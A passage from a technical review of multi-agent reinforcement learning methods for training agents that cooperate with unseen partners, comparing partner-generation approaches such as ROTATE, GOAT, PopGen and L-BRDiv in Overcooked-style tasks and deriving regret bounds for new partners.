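The best responses are a weaker point. In Asymmetric Advantages, the estimated regret stayed negative after the eighth round, though true regret cannot be negative. The new partner was scoring less with its supposed best response than with the ego agent. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the ego agent's growing robustness and partly to too little training in each round, since every partner and best response starts from scratch.

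### Why ROTATE weights past partners equally

The ego agent needs to keep practicing with old partners. Without the buffer, the generator could teach it LEFT, then RIGHT, then LEFT again once it had forgotten LEFT, and this cycle could repeat indefinitely. Removing the buffer lowered scores with held-out partners on every task except Asymmetric Advantages, which has few conventions to forget.

ROTATE picks partners from the buffer uniformly at random, even though it aims at the worst case and Villin and colleagues got better results by shifting weight toward hard partners. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for sampling uniformly. A worst-case sampler may concentrate on partners whose regret cannot be reduced, so that learning stalls. And if the sampler and the generator both followed the agent's current weaknesses, they might keep shifting training toward the latest one, and the agent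 could forget what it had already learned.

The adversarial pressure remains under uniform sampling, because the generator can produce another partner with any convention that still causes trouble. In a buffer of 20 partners, a convention that only one follows gets 5% of the games. If the generator produces it again, its share rises to 2 in 21, or nearly 10%. This reweighting is slow, and a partner that the agent finds hard may stay rare if the generator always finds another one slightly harder.

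A designer could combine ROTATE with Villin and colleagues' reweighting, perhaps with a minimum share for every partner, but Wang and colleagues leave worst-case sampling from the buffer to future work. They did train a new agent on the finished buffer to check whether the partners are useful without the alternating schedule. It did about as well as ROTATE's own agent on three tasks and worse on the other three, so most of the benefit seems to come from the partners.

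### Searching among plausible partners

ROTATE lets the generator produce any behavior and rewards it for competence, while GOAT (Generative Online Adversarial Training) restricts which behaviors the adversary can choose from. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* starts with a generative model trained to imitate cooperative play from a simulated population. The model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a complete partner. Similar codes tend to produce similar partners, and codes between those of two known partners can produce new ones.

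The model stays frozen, so the adversary controls only the code. In each round, the adversary proposes a code and the model produces the corresponding partner. That partner plays one game with a copy of itself and another with the ego agent, and the difference between the two scores estimates regret. The adversary learns to increase this estimate, while the ego agent learns to reduce it.

Using a copy in place of the best response saves a training run, but this shortcut can miss good partners with a fixed role. In the task where two agents must fetch different objects, a partner that always fetches the first object scores nothing with its own copy. GOAT would estimate the regret for this partner as zero or less, even if the ego agent also goes for the first object and fails every time. The same could happen with a cook who only passes onions.

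Freezing the model is also not enough to ensure cooperation, although according to the paper the model can't produce sabotage because it has seen only cooperative play. When the adversary's objective was to minimize the ego agent's score, it settled on a small group of low-scoring codes, including one for a partner that stood still in a corner. With regret as the objective, the adversary moved from one region of codes to another during training, and the ego agent performed better. A partner that stands still scores nothing with a copy of itself, so choosing it produces no regret.

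In a one-step game with several compatible pairs of actions, GOAT found every pair and favored those with higher rewards. CoMeDi also found every pair but gave them similar weight regardless of reward, while three other methods missed some. GOAT had an advantage here because its generative model was trained on eight CoMeDi agents. In two Overcooked kitchens, GOAT's agents learned faster than agents from four other methods and scored higher when paired with a program that imitates human players. In the more complex kitchen, they also scored highest with people.

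The paper acknowledges that the results depend heavily on the model's training data. If nobody in the simulated population passes onions across the counter, the adversary is unlikely to find a code for a partner who does. GOAT therefore searches more efficiently among the partners the model covers, but it can't be relied on to find others.

### Partners who suit somebody

Lauffer and colleagues instead require each generated partner to be rational, meaning it must be a best response to at least one policy its teammate could follow. In their small game, this rules out E, because C or D always scores more. If the ego agent plays A, the adversary's worst remaining choice is D, and the ego agent can improve by playing B more often. In the only equilibrium, the ego agent plays A and B with equal probability, which guarantees an average score of 0.5 with any rational partner.

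This condition is hard to write directly into a training objective, so Rational Policy Gradient enforces it with an extra agent called a manipulator. The partner trains mainly to score well with the manipulator, so it always learns to cooperate with at least one agent. The manipulator adjusts its own play so that the partner learns behavior that scores badly with the ego agent. To do this, it calculates how a change in its play would affect the partner's next learning steps and, through them, the ego agent's later score. The designer discards the manipulator after training.

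The partner also plays a small share of its training games with the ego agent. Otherwise, the manipulator could lower the score just by keeping the partner from experiencing the situations the ego agent creates. If this share is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

Lauffer and colleagues used the method to look for weaknesses in a self-play agent that scored 240 with its own copy in Cramped Room, and found a partner with which it scored 4.6. The agent's play depended on the two cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the partner had learned to move counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to step aside. A person could easily move counterclockwise too, so this failure is worth training against.

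A common way to generate varied partners is to train agents that score well with their own copies but badly with each other, but this can reward sabotage. In the same kitchen, agents from one such method scored 240 with their copies and 1.25 with each other, and CoMeDi's agents scored 220 and 2. They scored badly with each other because they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their teammates couldn't finish a dish, not because they followed incompatible conventions. With the rationality condition, scores were 240 in both cases.

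Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Cramped Room contains very little real diversity, but their counterclockwise partner suggests otherwise. The agents trained under the condition may score 240 with each other because they have learned to move in either direction, not because there is only one way to play.

CoMeDi's safeguard makes it hard for an agent to tell whether its teammate is a match. This can't work in a one-step game, where the agent has no chance to recognize its teammate anyway. Suppose a partner can follow its convention in a normal way, which scores 1 with a matching teammate and 0 with a mismatched one, or in a careless way, which scores 0.9 and −1. The careless way lowers the score by only 0.1 with a matching teammate but by 1 with a mismatched one, so training that rewards low scores with mismatched teammates can still favor it.

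A small competence bonus doesn't exclude the careless way either. Under ROTATE's start-of-game formula, the careless way is better for the generator whenever 0.1 × (1 + λ) < 1, that is, whenever λ is below 9. The rationality condition excludes it without a weight to tune.

Lauffer and colleagues also trained agents against such partners in a game where two players, who can't see each other's position, earn a point for collecting coins of the same color. The table compares the ego agent's scores under five training methods, both at the end of training and under two later attacks by rational partners. One attack maximizes regret and the other minimizes the score.

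| Training method | End of training | Regret attack | Score attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Score-minimizing partner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Score-minimizing partner, rational | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| PAIRED, rational | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Adversarial training largely failed without the rationality condition, but with it, both methods produced agents that did much better than the self-play agent under the regret attack. The self-play agent's score of 0.96 under the score attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the search behind that attack missed a weakness. Both attacks choose from rational partners, and the regret attack lowered the agent's score to 0.16, so a perfect search for the lowest score would have found 0.16 or less.

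The method also needs large amounts of data to calculate how one agent's behavior affects another's learning. When Lauffer and colleagues used it to train a varied population, adding the manipulators made training about three times slower. They have no proof that the method always converges to rational partners.

### Awkward but real partners

Wang and colleagues point out that neither the competence condition nor the rationality condition implies the other. In the five-round game, a partner who plays H until its teammate plays T, and then plays S, is a best response to a teammate who always plays H. The rationality condition therefore allows this partner, because it does not restrict what the partner would do in situations that this teammate never creates. ROTATE penalizes the partner in those situations.

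The rationality condition also has a loophole in games where one player can determine the score alone. If a teammate plays S, the team loses a point whatever the partner does, so every action, including S, is a best response. The same is true in Forced Coordination if a teammate does nothing, since no partner can serve a dish alone. A manipulator that needs the partner to learn something specific gains little by exploiting this loophole, but the formal condition doesn't prevent it from doing so.

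The rationality condition mostly leaves out slow or inexperienced people, because somebody who always takes a detour to the onion dispenser is rarely a best response to anyone who is trying to cook. ROTATE has no such rule, but its competence bonus has a similar effect. Suppose the best response can score 6 with a beginner and the ego agent scores 0. With λ = 4, the objective gives this beginner 5 × 6 − 0 = 30 points, less than the 5 × 10 − 10 = 40 it gives an expert with whom the ego agent already works perfectly. The generator will never choose the beginner, however badly the ego agent does with beginners. With λ = 1, the figures are 12 and 10, so the generator will prefer the beginner once the ego agent has mastered the experts' conventions.

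Some excluded partners are competent and well-meaning. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that shuts down for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. A teammate who keeps a safe distance can still earn the maximum score with it. A designer may have added the shutdown for safety, or a generator may have found that it raises regret. They argue from this example that sabotage is a property of the training objective, not of the behavior. But ROTATE's objective discourages the shutdown in either case, because no teammate can finish a dish afterward. An ego agent that will work near such machines still needs to practice keeping its distance.

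GOAT can include beginners and cautious robots if its generative model was trained on data from such partners, which could include recordings of real people. The other two methods don't need this data to find new conventions, but a designer who uses them should add these partners to the training population by hand. For example, the designer could add Fictitious Co-Play's half-trained snapshots to ROTATE's buffer without requiring them to maximize any objective.

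## Building a population that covers the possible partners

Reweighting and GOAT's search both depend on coverage, which is how fully the training population includes partners like those the agent meets in use. Designers cannot list every possible partner, so they have to decide how the training partners should differ. Researchers have varied partners' skill, actions and preferences, as well as the responses they require from the agent. Each choice assumes something about how people differ.

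### Skill and actions

Fictitious Co-Play varies the partners' random seeds and training time. It assumes that people follow conventions that self-play tends to find, and that beginners make the same mistakes as half-trained networks.

Experiments in *PopGen* cast doubt on the first assumption. In a task with four equally good meeting points, populations of four self-play agents covered only 2.8 of the points on average. In Overcooked, 80% of the kitchen tasks that self-play agents completed were fetching onions and putting them in the pot. Earlier snapshots of these agents only add less skilled versions of the same habits. The agents served almost no soup, though, so they may have trained too briefly to learn other ways of dividing the work.

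Maximum-entropy population training, the method of Zhao and colleagues, varies actions. Each partner trains with a copy of itself and earns a bonus for actions that the population rarely takes. For n partners, the average policy is

σ̄(a | s) = (1/n) · Σ σᵢ(a | s), summed over all n partners,

and the reward for taking action a in state s is

r(s,a) − c · ln σ̄(a | s),

where r is the team's reward and c sets the size of the bonus. An action with an average probability of 90% earns a bonus of about 0.1c, while one with an average probability of 1% earns 4.6c. On average, the bonus equals c times the entropy of σ̄, which measures how evenly the average policy spreads its probability over the actions.

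Zhao and colleagues start from a more direct measure of variety, which adds the partners' average randomness to the average difference between every pair of them. Computing it requires comparing every pair, and it has no upper limit, which can make training unstable. They prove that the entropy of the average policy never exceeds this measure, so a population whose average policy has high entropy also scores high on it.

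Both measures reward randomness as well as different conventions. *PopGen* points out that the entropy of the average policy is the sum of the randomness within partners and the disagreement between them. Suppose one partner always goes left and another always goes right. Their average policy is an even split, with an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Two partners who each choose a direction by tossing a coin have the same average policy, but neither follows a convention.

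A large bonus does seem to produce randomness. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, Zhao and colleagues measured a population entropy of 0.99 without the bonus and 1.79 with c = 0.04. The maximum for six actions is ln 6, also about 1.79. If each of the five partners always took the same action in a given state, the entropy could reach only ln 5, or about 1.61, so the partners must have been acting partly at random.

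Zhang and colleagues measured only the disagreement, in populations of eight. Disagreement averaged 0.34 for maximum-entropy partners and 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play partners across the five standard kitchens. In Forced Coordination, the maximum-entropy partners disagreed less (0.20 against 0.28), and two of them were almost identical.

Maximum-entropy training assumes that people differ in what they do in a given situation. They surely do, but many of these differences don't matter to a teammate. Two cooks who carry onions to the pot by different routes usually need the same help. Trajectory diversity, an older measure that compares whole games instead of single actions, has the same weakness.

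### Preferences and recorded play

Hidden-utility partners differ in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives each simulated partner a private reward, a weighted sum of events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, with the weights drawn at random. The partner learns to maximize its private reward, while a teammate learns to maximize the team's score. For example, a large weight on picking up tomatoes can produce a cook who fetches only tomatoes, regardless of the orders. Since different weights often lead to similar behavior, the method keeps the partners whose event counts differ most.

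Training partners on private rewards, defined over a list of events the designer chooses, produces partners that self-play for the team's reward would never produce. The method assumes that people pursue their own aims competently and that the list includes whatever they care about. A forgetful cook violates the first assumption, because no private reward makes forgetting worthwhile.

Recorded play lets the designer rely less on guesses about how partners will play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents GAMMA, which trains a generative model on recorded games and then samples latent codes that the model turns into new partners. The recordings can come from simulated partners, people or both. If there are only a few human recordings, the designer can find the codes that reproduce them and sample more partners from nearby codes.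 GOAT uses the same kind of model, but an adversary picks the codes.

GAMMA assumes that future partners resemble the recorded ones or blends of them. Simulated recordings can add variety to the population without making it realistic. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), an earlier version of the GOAT paper, cites the GAMMA study for the claim that even populations designed for diversity match real human partners poorly.

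### Covering responses instead of partners

An ego agent doesn't need a separate policy for every partner if many partners have the same best response. In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) therefore propose covering the best responses rather than every possible partner. A coverage set is a set of policies containing a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any one policy would leave some partner without a best response.

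A minimum coverage set in this sense isn't always the smallest one possible. With two partners, a policy that is a best response to both forms a minimum coverage set by itself. Two other policies also form a minimum coverage set if one is a best response to only the first partner and the other to only the second.

Under this definition, a new training partner adds coverage only if it needs a response that the other partners don't. Partners with different descriptions can need nearly the same response. In *PopGen*, one test partner only fetches dishes and serves soup, while another waits at the pot until the soup is ready and then serves it. An agent trained with the *PopGen* method treated them almost identically, putting an average of 5.18 onions per game in the pot with the first and 5.20 with the second, and the team scored 53 points with each. Conversely, two cooks who look nearly the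 same can need different responses if one steps aside to the left and the other to the right.

However, the definition leaves out learning. A network may have learned the right response to a partner and still fail because the partner's timing creates an unfamiliar situation. Gessler and colleagues found that such situations were the main source of failure in Overcooked. Training with a second partner who needs the same response can therefore still be useful.

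Rahman and colleagues can't check every possible partner, so their algorithm, L-BRDiv, trains a fixed number of partners, each paired with its own response. It maximizes the total score of these pairs under two conditions:

- With each partner, that partner's own response must score at least τ more than any of the other responses.
- Each response must score at least τ more with its own partner than with any of the other partners.

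Here τ is a small positive number. The first condition stops the algorithm from filling the population with partners who all need the same response.

Earlier methods used incompatibility to make the population diverse. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, warn that agents trained to act differently may learn only variations of one solution. Incompatibility methods reward each pair of agents for scoring well together and subtract some multiple of the scores that mismatched pairs get. Rahman and colleagues use a game in which two agents each walk to one of four corners to show that this can miss important partners.

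| Ego agent's corner | Partner goes to A | Partner goes to B | Partner goes to C | Partner goes to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to each partner is to go to the same corner, so full coverage takes one partner per corner. In that population, the matched pairs score 10 + 10 + 8 + 8 = 36 and the mismatched pairs score 48 in total. In a population with two A-partners and two B-partners, the matched pairs score 40 and the mismatched pairs also score 40. If the method subtracts w times the mismatched scores, the full population is worth 36 − 48w and the redundant one 40 − 40w. The redundant population is worth more at every w, so tuning the weight can't make the full population score higher.

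L-BRDiv rejects the redundant population because the two responses that go to A score the same with an A-partner. It accepts a C-partner because going to C with that partner scores 8, while going to A or B scores 6. L-BRDiv gives each condition its own weight instead of using one fixed weight. Each weight grows while the population violates the condition and shrinks once the population satisfies it.

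In the experiments, L-BRDiv was the only method to find all four corners, except in one task where agents always scored zero if they went to different corners. Every method found all four in that task, and L-BRDiv's agent did slightly worse because its training partners sometimes strayed on their way to a corner. In the other three tasks, L-BRDiv produced more robust agents than two incompatibility methods. In a foraging task with six possible orders for collecting three objects, it found five orders in three runs and four in the other.

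### When the agent can't tell partners apart

In the game with LEFT, RIGHT and ALONE, a population of left-types and right-types has the coverage set {LEFT, RIGHT}. ALONE is not in it because matching the partner's choice scores more with either type. ALONE is a best response only to an unpredictable partner, one who goes right between 40% and 60% of the time.

Yet ALONE guarantees 6 points when the agent doesn't know which type it faces, while an agent limited to the coverage set can guarantee an average of only 5. A coverage set built from fixed types is therefore enough only if the agent can identify its partner before it has to choose an action. Rahman and colleagues assume that the agent can infer the partner's policy, and their agents play several games with the same partner and remember the results. Even then, the agent has to act before it has any information, and in the two-round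 version of the small game, the policy with the best guarantee still opens with ALONE.

This doesn't make left-types and right-types bad training partners, because ordinary training doesn't restrict the agent to the coverage set, and under equal weights it would learn ALONE. But L-BRDiv could not add the unpredictable partner to this population. The second condition requires a response to do better with its own partner than with others, and ALONE scores 6 with everyone.

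*ConventionPlay* (2026) makes identification part of the training. It assumes the designer already has a set of solutions, and it places hidden limits on which ones the training partners can carry out. The ego agent has to explore to find out what each partner can do, and it is also uncertain which solution the partner prefers.

### Specialists and overfit partners

A population can look varied even if no partner has a recognizable style. *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (Charakorn et al., 2024) therefore distinguishes diversity from specialization. The paper describes each game by some characteristic, which in its kitchen experiments is the recipe the team completed. Diversity is the entropy of the recipes across the whole population, and specialization is the negative of the average entropy of each partner's recipes.

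If one cook always makes onion soup and another always makes tomato soup, diversity is 0.69 and specialization is 0, its highest possible value. If both cooks pick a recipe at random, diversity is still 0.69, but specialization falls to −0.69. The sum of the two measures is the mutual information between partner and recipe, which measures how much knowing the partner helps predict the recipe. It is 0.69 for the specialists and 0 for the cooks who choose at random. The bonus in maximum-entropy training is the same for both pairs, because it depends only on the population's average behavior.

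Charakorn and colleagues found that unspecialized partners produce less robust agents, and the small game suggests why. If all training partners toss coins, the agent learns to play ALONE every time and has no reason to watch what its partner does, so it never learns to match a left-type. Training only with specialists, however, leaves the agent unprepared for unpredictable partners. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds with each partner and has learned to open with ALONE and then match whatever it saw. With a partner who tosses a coin, it averages 5 points per round after the opening and 51 in total, whereas playing ALONE every round would earn 60. The population should therefore include some unpredictable partners too.

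Training partners to be incompatible produces diverse specialists, but Charakorn and colleagues found that these partners overfit, cooperating only with the teammate they trained with. The researchers measure overfitting as the partners' failure rate when playing with an ideal generalist. The coded openings and sabotage that rival methods are designed to prevent are extreme forms of the same problem. Mixed play, the safeguard in CoMeDi, reduces overfitting but can make the partners less specialized.

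SpecTRL remedies overfitting in a partner population by training new partners from the existing ones. Each new partner earns the team's reward, so it learns to steer the original partner toward cooperative behavior. In a second version, it also learns directly from the original's choice of actions, which preserves the population's diversity. The new populations produced more robust agents than the original ones did.

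### Partners described in words

*PopGen* uses language models to produce varied styles of play directly. A language model writes many short descriptions of possible partners, such as a cook who specializes in carrying onions to the pot, selects the best ones, and turns each into a program that plays the game. Another model checks recorded games to see whether the program behaves as described, and an advisor suggests corrections for the next attempt. The approach assumes that a language model would describe the strategies people use, but hesitation and poor timing are harder to put into words than a division of labor.

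The programs matched their descriptions in 66% of test games on average, compared with 43% for partners trained by reinforcement learning on a reward function that the language model wrote.

The table compares each agent's score with the held-out partner it did worst with, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations. The maximum score in the meeting task is 2 points.

| Task | *PopGen* | Self-play population | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | CoMeDi |
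|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at a landmark | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.57 | 1.40 ± 0.52 |
| Foraging | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.49 ± 0.08 |
| Hunting prey | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 1.04 ± 0.14 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 0.64 ± 0.21 |
| Overcooked | 31.2 ± 44.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |

*PopGen* is clearly ahead only in the hunting task. It ties with CoMeDi in the meeting task, and its result in Overcooked varies greatly between runs. It averages 121 points with the four held-out partners in Overcooked, against 86 for CoMeDi, but most of that comes from its score of 341 with one partner, who loads and starts the pots. With the two partners who only serve, CoMeDi scores 141 and 112, while *PopGen* scores 53 with each.

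The test also favors *PopGen* somewhat. The researchers wrote the held-out partners by hand, without a language model, but the Overcooked partners all follow fixed roles like those *PopGen* generates. *PopGen*'s ego agent practiced more often with partners it did badly with, as in maximum-entropy training, so the comparison with Fictitious Co-Play doesn't isolate the effect of the population.

A separate experiment in Overcooked varied the number of distinct partners from one to eight, using copies to keep the population at eight. With one or two distinct partners, every run scored close to zero with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, the worst score was considerably higher, averaging as much as 39 points. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised the average score over all held-out partners by 34%, and adding more brought little further gain. The variety of the descriptions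 also leveled off at four. A handful of well-chosen partners may therefore be enough in a kitchen with only a few roles, but this is weak evidence about tasks with many more conventions.

### Partners who have to take a detour

State-Blocked Coordination, the method of Kang and colleagues, produces varied partners by penalizing them for approaching particular states. The program picks these states from earlier games, and the partner learns to finish the task while avoiding them. The ego agent has no information about which states are penalized, and it trains with these partners half the time and with copies of itself the other half. Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, would prevent any soup from reaching the counter. The program therefore estimates how much each blocked state lowers the score and gradually stops choosing the ones that lower it most.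 The method assumes that people's departures from the best plan resemble sensible detours.

Kang and colleagues first tested the method in a game where four agents have to spread out to four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and a population of a few self-play agents can't contain all of them. State-blocked agents scored 957 in cross-play, close to their 982 in self-play. Fictitious Co-Play scored 236 in cross-play, and the other methods scored lower. In Overcooked, the cross-play scores were as follows.

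| Layout | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | GAMMA | Cross-environment | State-blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 83 | 74 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 143 | 142 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 205 | 182 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 43 | 129 | 81 | 160 |

Without the state-blocked partners, the score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. It fell to 69 when the agent trained only with those partners and not with copies of itself. Blocking one state at a time worked best in most layouts, probably because blocking more leaves the partner too few good ways to play.

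The margins over other methods may be inflated, because Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment but ran the others as published. They report that their agents also did best with partners trained by other methods, which is stronger evidence of coverage than cross-play.

### Varying the task instead of the partner

A partner who avoids a blocked state behaves as if the kitchen contained an obstacle that the ego agent can't see. Changing the kitchen itself may be simpler. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that varied tasks can replace varied partners. Their agent trains only with copies of itself, but in a different layout each time.

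Jha and colleagues argue that population methods have to train a new set of partners for every kitchen, which takes extra computation, and that the resulting ego agent often fails if somebody moves the pot. They also argue that an agent learns the structure of the task by practicing in many kitchens, rather than the sequence of moves it would learn in a single one, such as going to the third square from the left. Because an arbitrary convention tied to one square stops working once the layout changes, the agent has to rely on habits that are useful everywhere, such as keeping out of a partner's way.

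The first test is a game in which two agents must step onto different goal squares, so two conventions work equally well in a fixed layout. Cross-environment agents scored 0.931 in cross-play on a layout they had never trained on, compared with 0.955 for an ideal player. They outscored self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had trained on that layout. When agents could see only the squares around them, cross-environment agents scored 0.74, Fictitious Co-Play agents 0.61 and self-play agents 0.03.

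For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and trained every method for 3 billion steps. The cross-environment agents averaged 131 points in cross-play on the five standard layouts, more than any method trained on those layouts. In 100 other new kitchens, the agents trained on a single layout scored zero.

To check that the cross-environment agents hadn't all settled on the same strategy, Jha and colleagues paired agents from different methods and used the scores to simulate a population in which successful methods spread. The population moved toward cross-environment training or a version with extra practice on the test layout. This is good evidence that the agents don't depend on a habit shared only by agents trained the same way.

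Other results are less favorable to cross-environment training. When the first game had a second pair of goals, and so four workable strategies, the cross-environment score on the fixed layout dropped to 0.40, still above Fictitious Co-Play's 0.25. In Kang and colleagues' table, cross-environment agents score below Fictitious Co-Play in three of the four layouts, although the difference in Cramped Room is within the variation between runs. Kang and colleagues trained Fictitious Co-Play for 30 million steps, whereas Jha and colleagues used 3 billion. Longer training in one kitchen may make conventions more rigid, but the two groups' implementations also differ in other ways.

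### Varying both

Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) found a task in which training in varied environments does not prepare agents well enough for new partners. Two agents in a small grid world earn a reward when both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Cross-environment agents handled new goal positions well with familiar partners but scored lower with new ones.

Moving the goals rules out a convention such as "meet in this corner", but self-play agents can still settle on one such as "meet at the upper goal" and follow it in every layout. This may explain the drop, although Zhang and colleagues don't identify which conventions the agents learned.

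Cross-Environment Co-Play extends Fictitious Co-Play by varying the environment both when the partners train and when the ego agent trains with them. The ego agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do. When both the partners and the goal positions were new, agents trained this way scored about twice as much as plain cross-environment agents. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed whenever the goals moved. In Overcooked, the combined method had the highest cross-play scores on the five standard layouts and on 100 other kitchens, none of which it had trained on.

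In an earlier attempt to combine the two kinds of variety, Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens while the agent's partner acted at random half of the time. The cross-play score on the standard layouts fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that random partners in changing kitchens made the task too noisy for the size of their network and the length of training.

The partners in Zhang and colleagues' population differ because they have their own conventions. In one situation in Coordination Ring, some start moving clockwise and others counterclockwise. An ego agent can learn to recognize such habits, but not to predict random moves. The prediction task also matters, since removing it clearly lowered cross-play scores.

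Some of the gain may come from additional training. Each agent trains for 3 billion steps, so the six training partners and the ego agent together use seven times as much experience as one cross-environment agent. The combined method's advantage over Fictitious Co-Play can't come from more varied actions within a single kitchen, because its partners' actions were no more varied, with an average disagreement of 0.30 against 0.31.

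## What can be guaranteed for a partner never seen in training

Even a very varied training population won't contain exact copies of the people the ego agent later works with. A designer can guarantee something about the agent's performance with those people only by making assumptions about how they relate to the training partners or how they will react to the agent.

### Familiar partners in new proportions

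Suppose everyone the agent meets behaves like one of its training partners, and only the proportions are new. Equal-weight training then gives some protection, because regret is never negative. If the agent's average regret over n equally weighted partners is r, its regrets add up to n·r, and no single regret can exceed that sum:

R(π,σ) ≤ n·r for every training partner σ.

In the small game, LEFT has an average regret of 5 over one left-type and one right-type, and its regret with right-types is 2 × 5 = 10, which equals the bound. The bound therefore can't be improved without knowing more about the agent, but it is weak for large populations. With the 96 partners of Fictitious Co-Play, an average regret of 2 points allows a regret of 192 with one of them, which is almost complete failure in a kitchen where good teams score 200.

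The limit on regret is lower for a convention that several training partners share. If the agent has the same regret with g of the n partners, those g regrets total at most n·r, so each is at most n·r/g. If ten of the 96 partners follow a convention, the limit drops from 192 points to about 19.

The designer may also know roughly how far the real proportions can drift. Suppose no partner is more than κ times as common in use as in training, so that β(σ) ≤ κ/n for every partner. The average regret in use is then

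L(π,β) = Σ β(σ) · R(π,σ) ≤ (κ/n) · Σ R(π,σ) = κ·r, with both sums over all partners σ.

If no kind of partner becomes more than five times as common in use as it was in training, an average regret of 2 points can rise to at most 10. Limiting this growth to a factor of κ gives the same uncertainty set as conditional value at risk with α = 1/κ. The largest possible κ is n, which occurs when only one of the training partners appears in use, and the limit is then n·r again.

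The limit for an agent trained for the worst case doesn't need either factor. ALONE's average regret is 4 under every mix, whereas the n·r bound only guarantees that it is at most 8. But all these limits require true regrets. Estimated regrets can be negative, as Wang and colleagues found in one kitchen, and a negative estimate for one partner can offset a large regret with another.

The assumption covers slightly more than exact copies of training partners. Someone who plays as a left-type in some games and a right-type in others is a mix of the two, and the limits apply to that person's average over games. But a partner who switches mid-game may do things that no training partner does. If that makes them a new type, their nominal weight is zero, so no finite κ is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds.

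### Partners who resemble the training partners

Villin and colleagues extend the worst-case guarantees to new partners who are close to a training partner. They measure closeness by comparing how likely two partners are to take each action in the same situation. For a single partner, the distance is

d(σ,σ′) = the largest value, over all situations, of Σ |σ(a) − σ′(a)|, summed over the partner's actions a.

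This sum ranges from 0 to 2. If one cook steps aside in a corridor 70% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, and both otherwise wait, the sum is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. With several partners, the sum includes the differences for all of them.

A training population is an ε-net if every partner the agent might meet is within a distance ε of some training partner. Let T be the number of steps in a game and q the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can bring. Villin and colleagues prove that

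lowest score with any real partner > lowest score with any training partner − εT²q/2.

The corresponding result for regret is

largest regret with any real partner < largest regret with any training partner + εT²q.

The allowance for regret is twice as large because the best response's score and the ego agent's score can both change. Villin and colleagues state these results for policies that solve the worst-case games, but their proof works for any policy. Worst-case training improves the policy's result with its training partners, but doesn't reduce how much worse that result can get with a new partner.

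The T² comes from adding up the effects of each step. A small change in the partner's behavior at one step can alter the expected reward at that step by εq. It can also shift a total probability of ε between the possible next states, which affect all the remaining rewards. With j steps still to come, the change can therefore lower the total expected reward by up to εq(1 + j), and the sum over all steps is about εT²q/2.

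If rewards are never negative, no score can be below 0 or above Tq. The guarantee for scores is then useful only if the lowest training score is larger than εT²q/2. Since that score is at most Tq, this requires

εT²q/2 < Tq, or ε < 2/T.

For a game of 400 steps, ε must be below 0.005. At that limit, the two partners need to differ on only 0.25% of moves (half the distance), or one move per game. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a person who departs from every training partner more than about once a game. A more careful argument could halve the loss for non-negative rewards, but that would only raise the limit to about 0.01.

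Even 0.005 is too high for Overcooked, because it assumes that the team can earn the maximum reward at every step. A delivery earns 20 points, but a good team makes only about ten per game. If the agent's lowest training score is 200, the condition is ε < 2 × 200 / (400² × 20) = 0.000125. The real partner may then differ from the training partner on less than one move in 16,000, or one move in 40 games.

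Small differences can do this much damage when mistakes are permanent. A cook might behave exactly like a training partner except for a 0.25% chance at each step of breaking the only pot. In a game of 400 steps, the pot lasts about 253 steps on average, so the team loses about 37% of its score. In most kitchens, a wrong step wastes only a second or two, and the real loss is far smaller. The lemma covers both cases, so it has to allow for a loss as large as the one from the broken pot.

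Building an ε-net is also hard. If the partner chooses between two actions in a single situation and ε = 0.005, each training partner covers a range of half a percentage point in the probability of choosing the first action, so covering every possible probability takes 200 partners. The distance between two partners depends on the situation where they differ most, so covering ten such situations takes a partner for every combination of probabilities, which is 200¹⁰ partners, or about 10²³. People won't use all these combinations, but the designer doesn't know in advance which ones they will use.

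Much of this effort would go into differences that don't matter. Two cooks who take different routes to the pot are at the maximum distance of 2, even if they need the same help and the choice comes up once in a hundred games. Minimum coverage sets count two partners as different only if they need different responses. A designer could apply that idea here by assuming that each real partner produces nearly the same scores as some training partner. If no policy's score differs by more than x points between the two, regret rises by at most 2x. This bound avoids the factor of T², but checking the assumption requires playing many games with the real partner.

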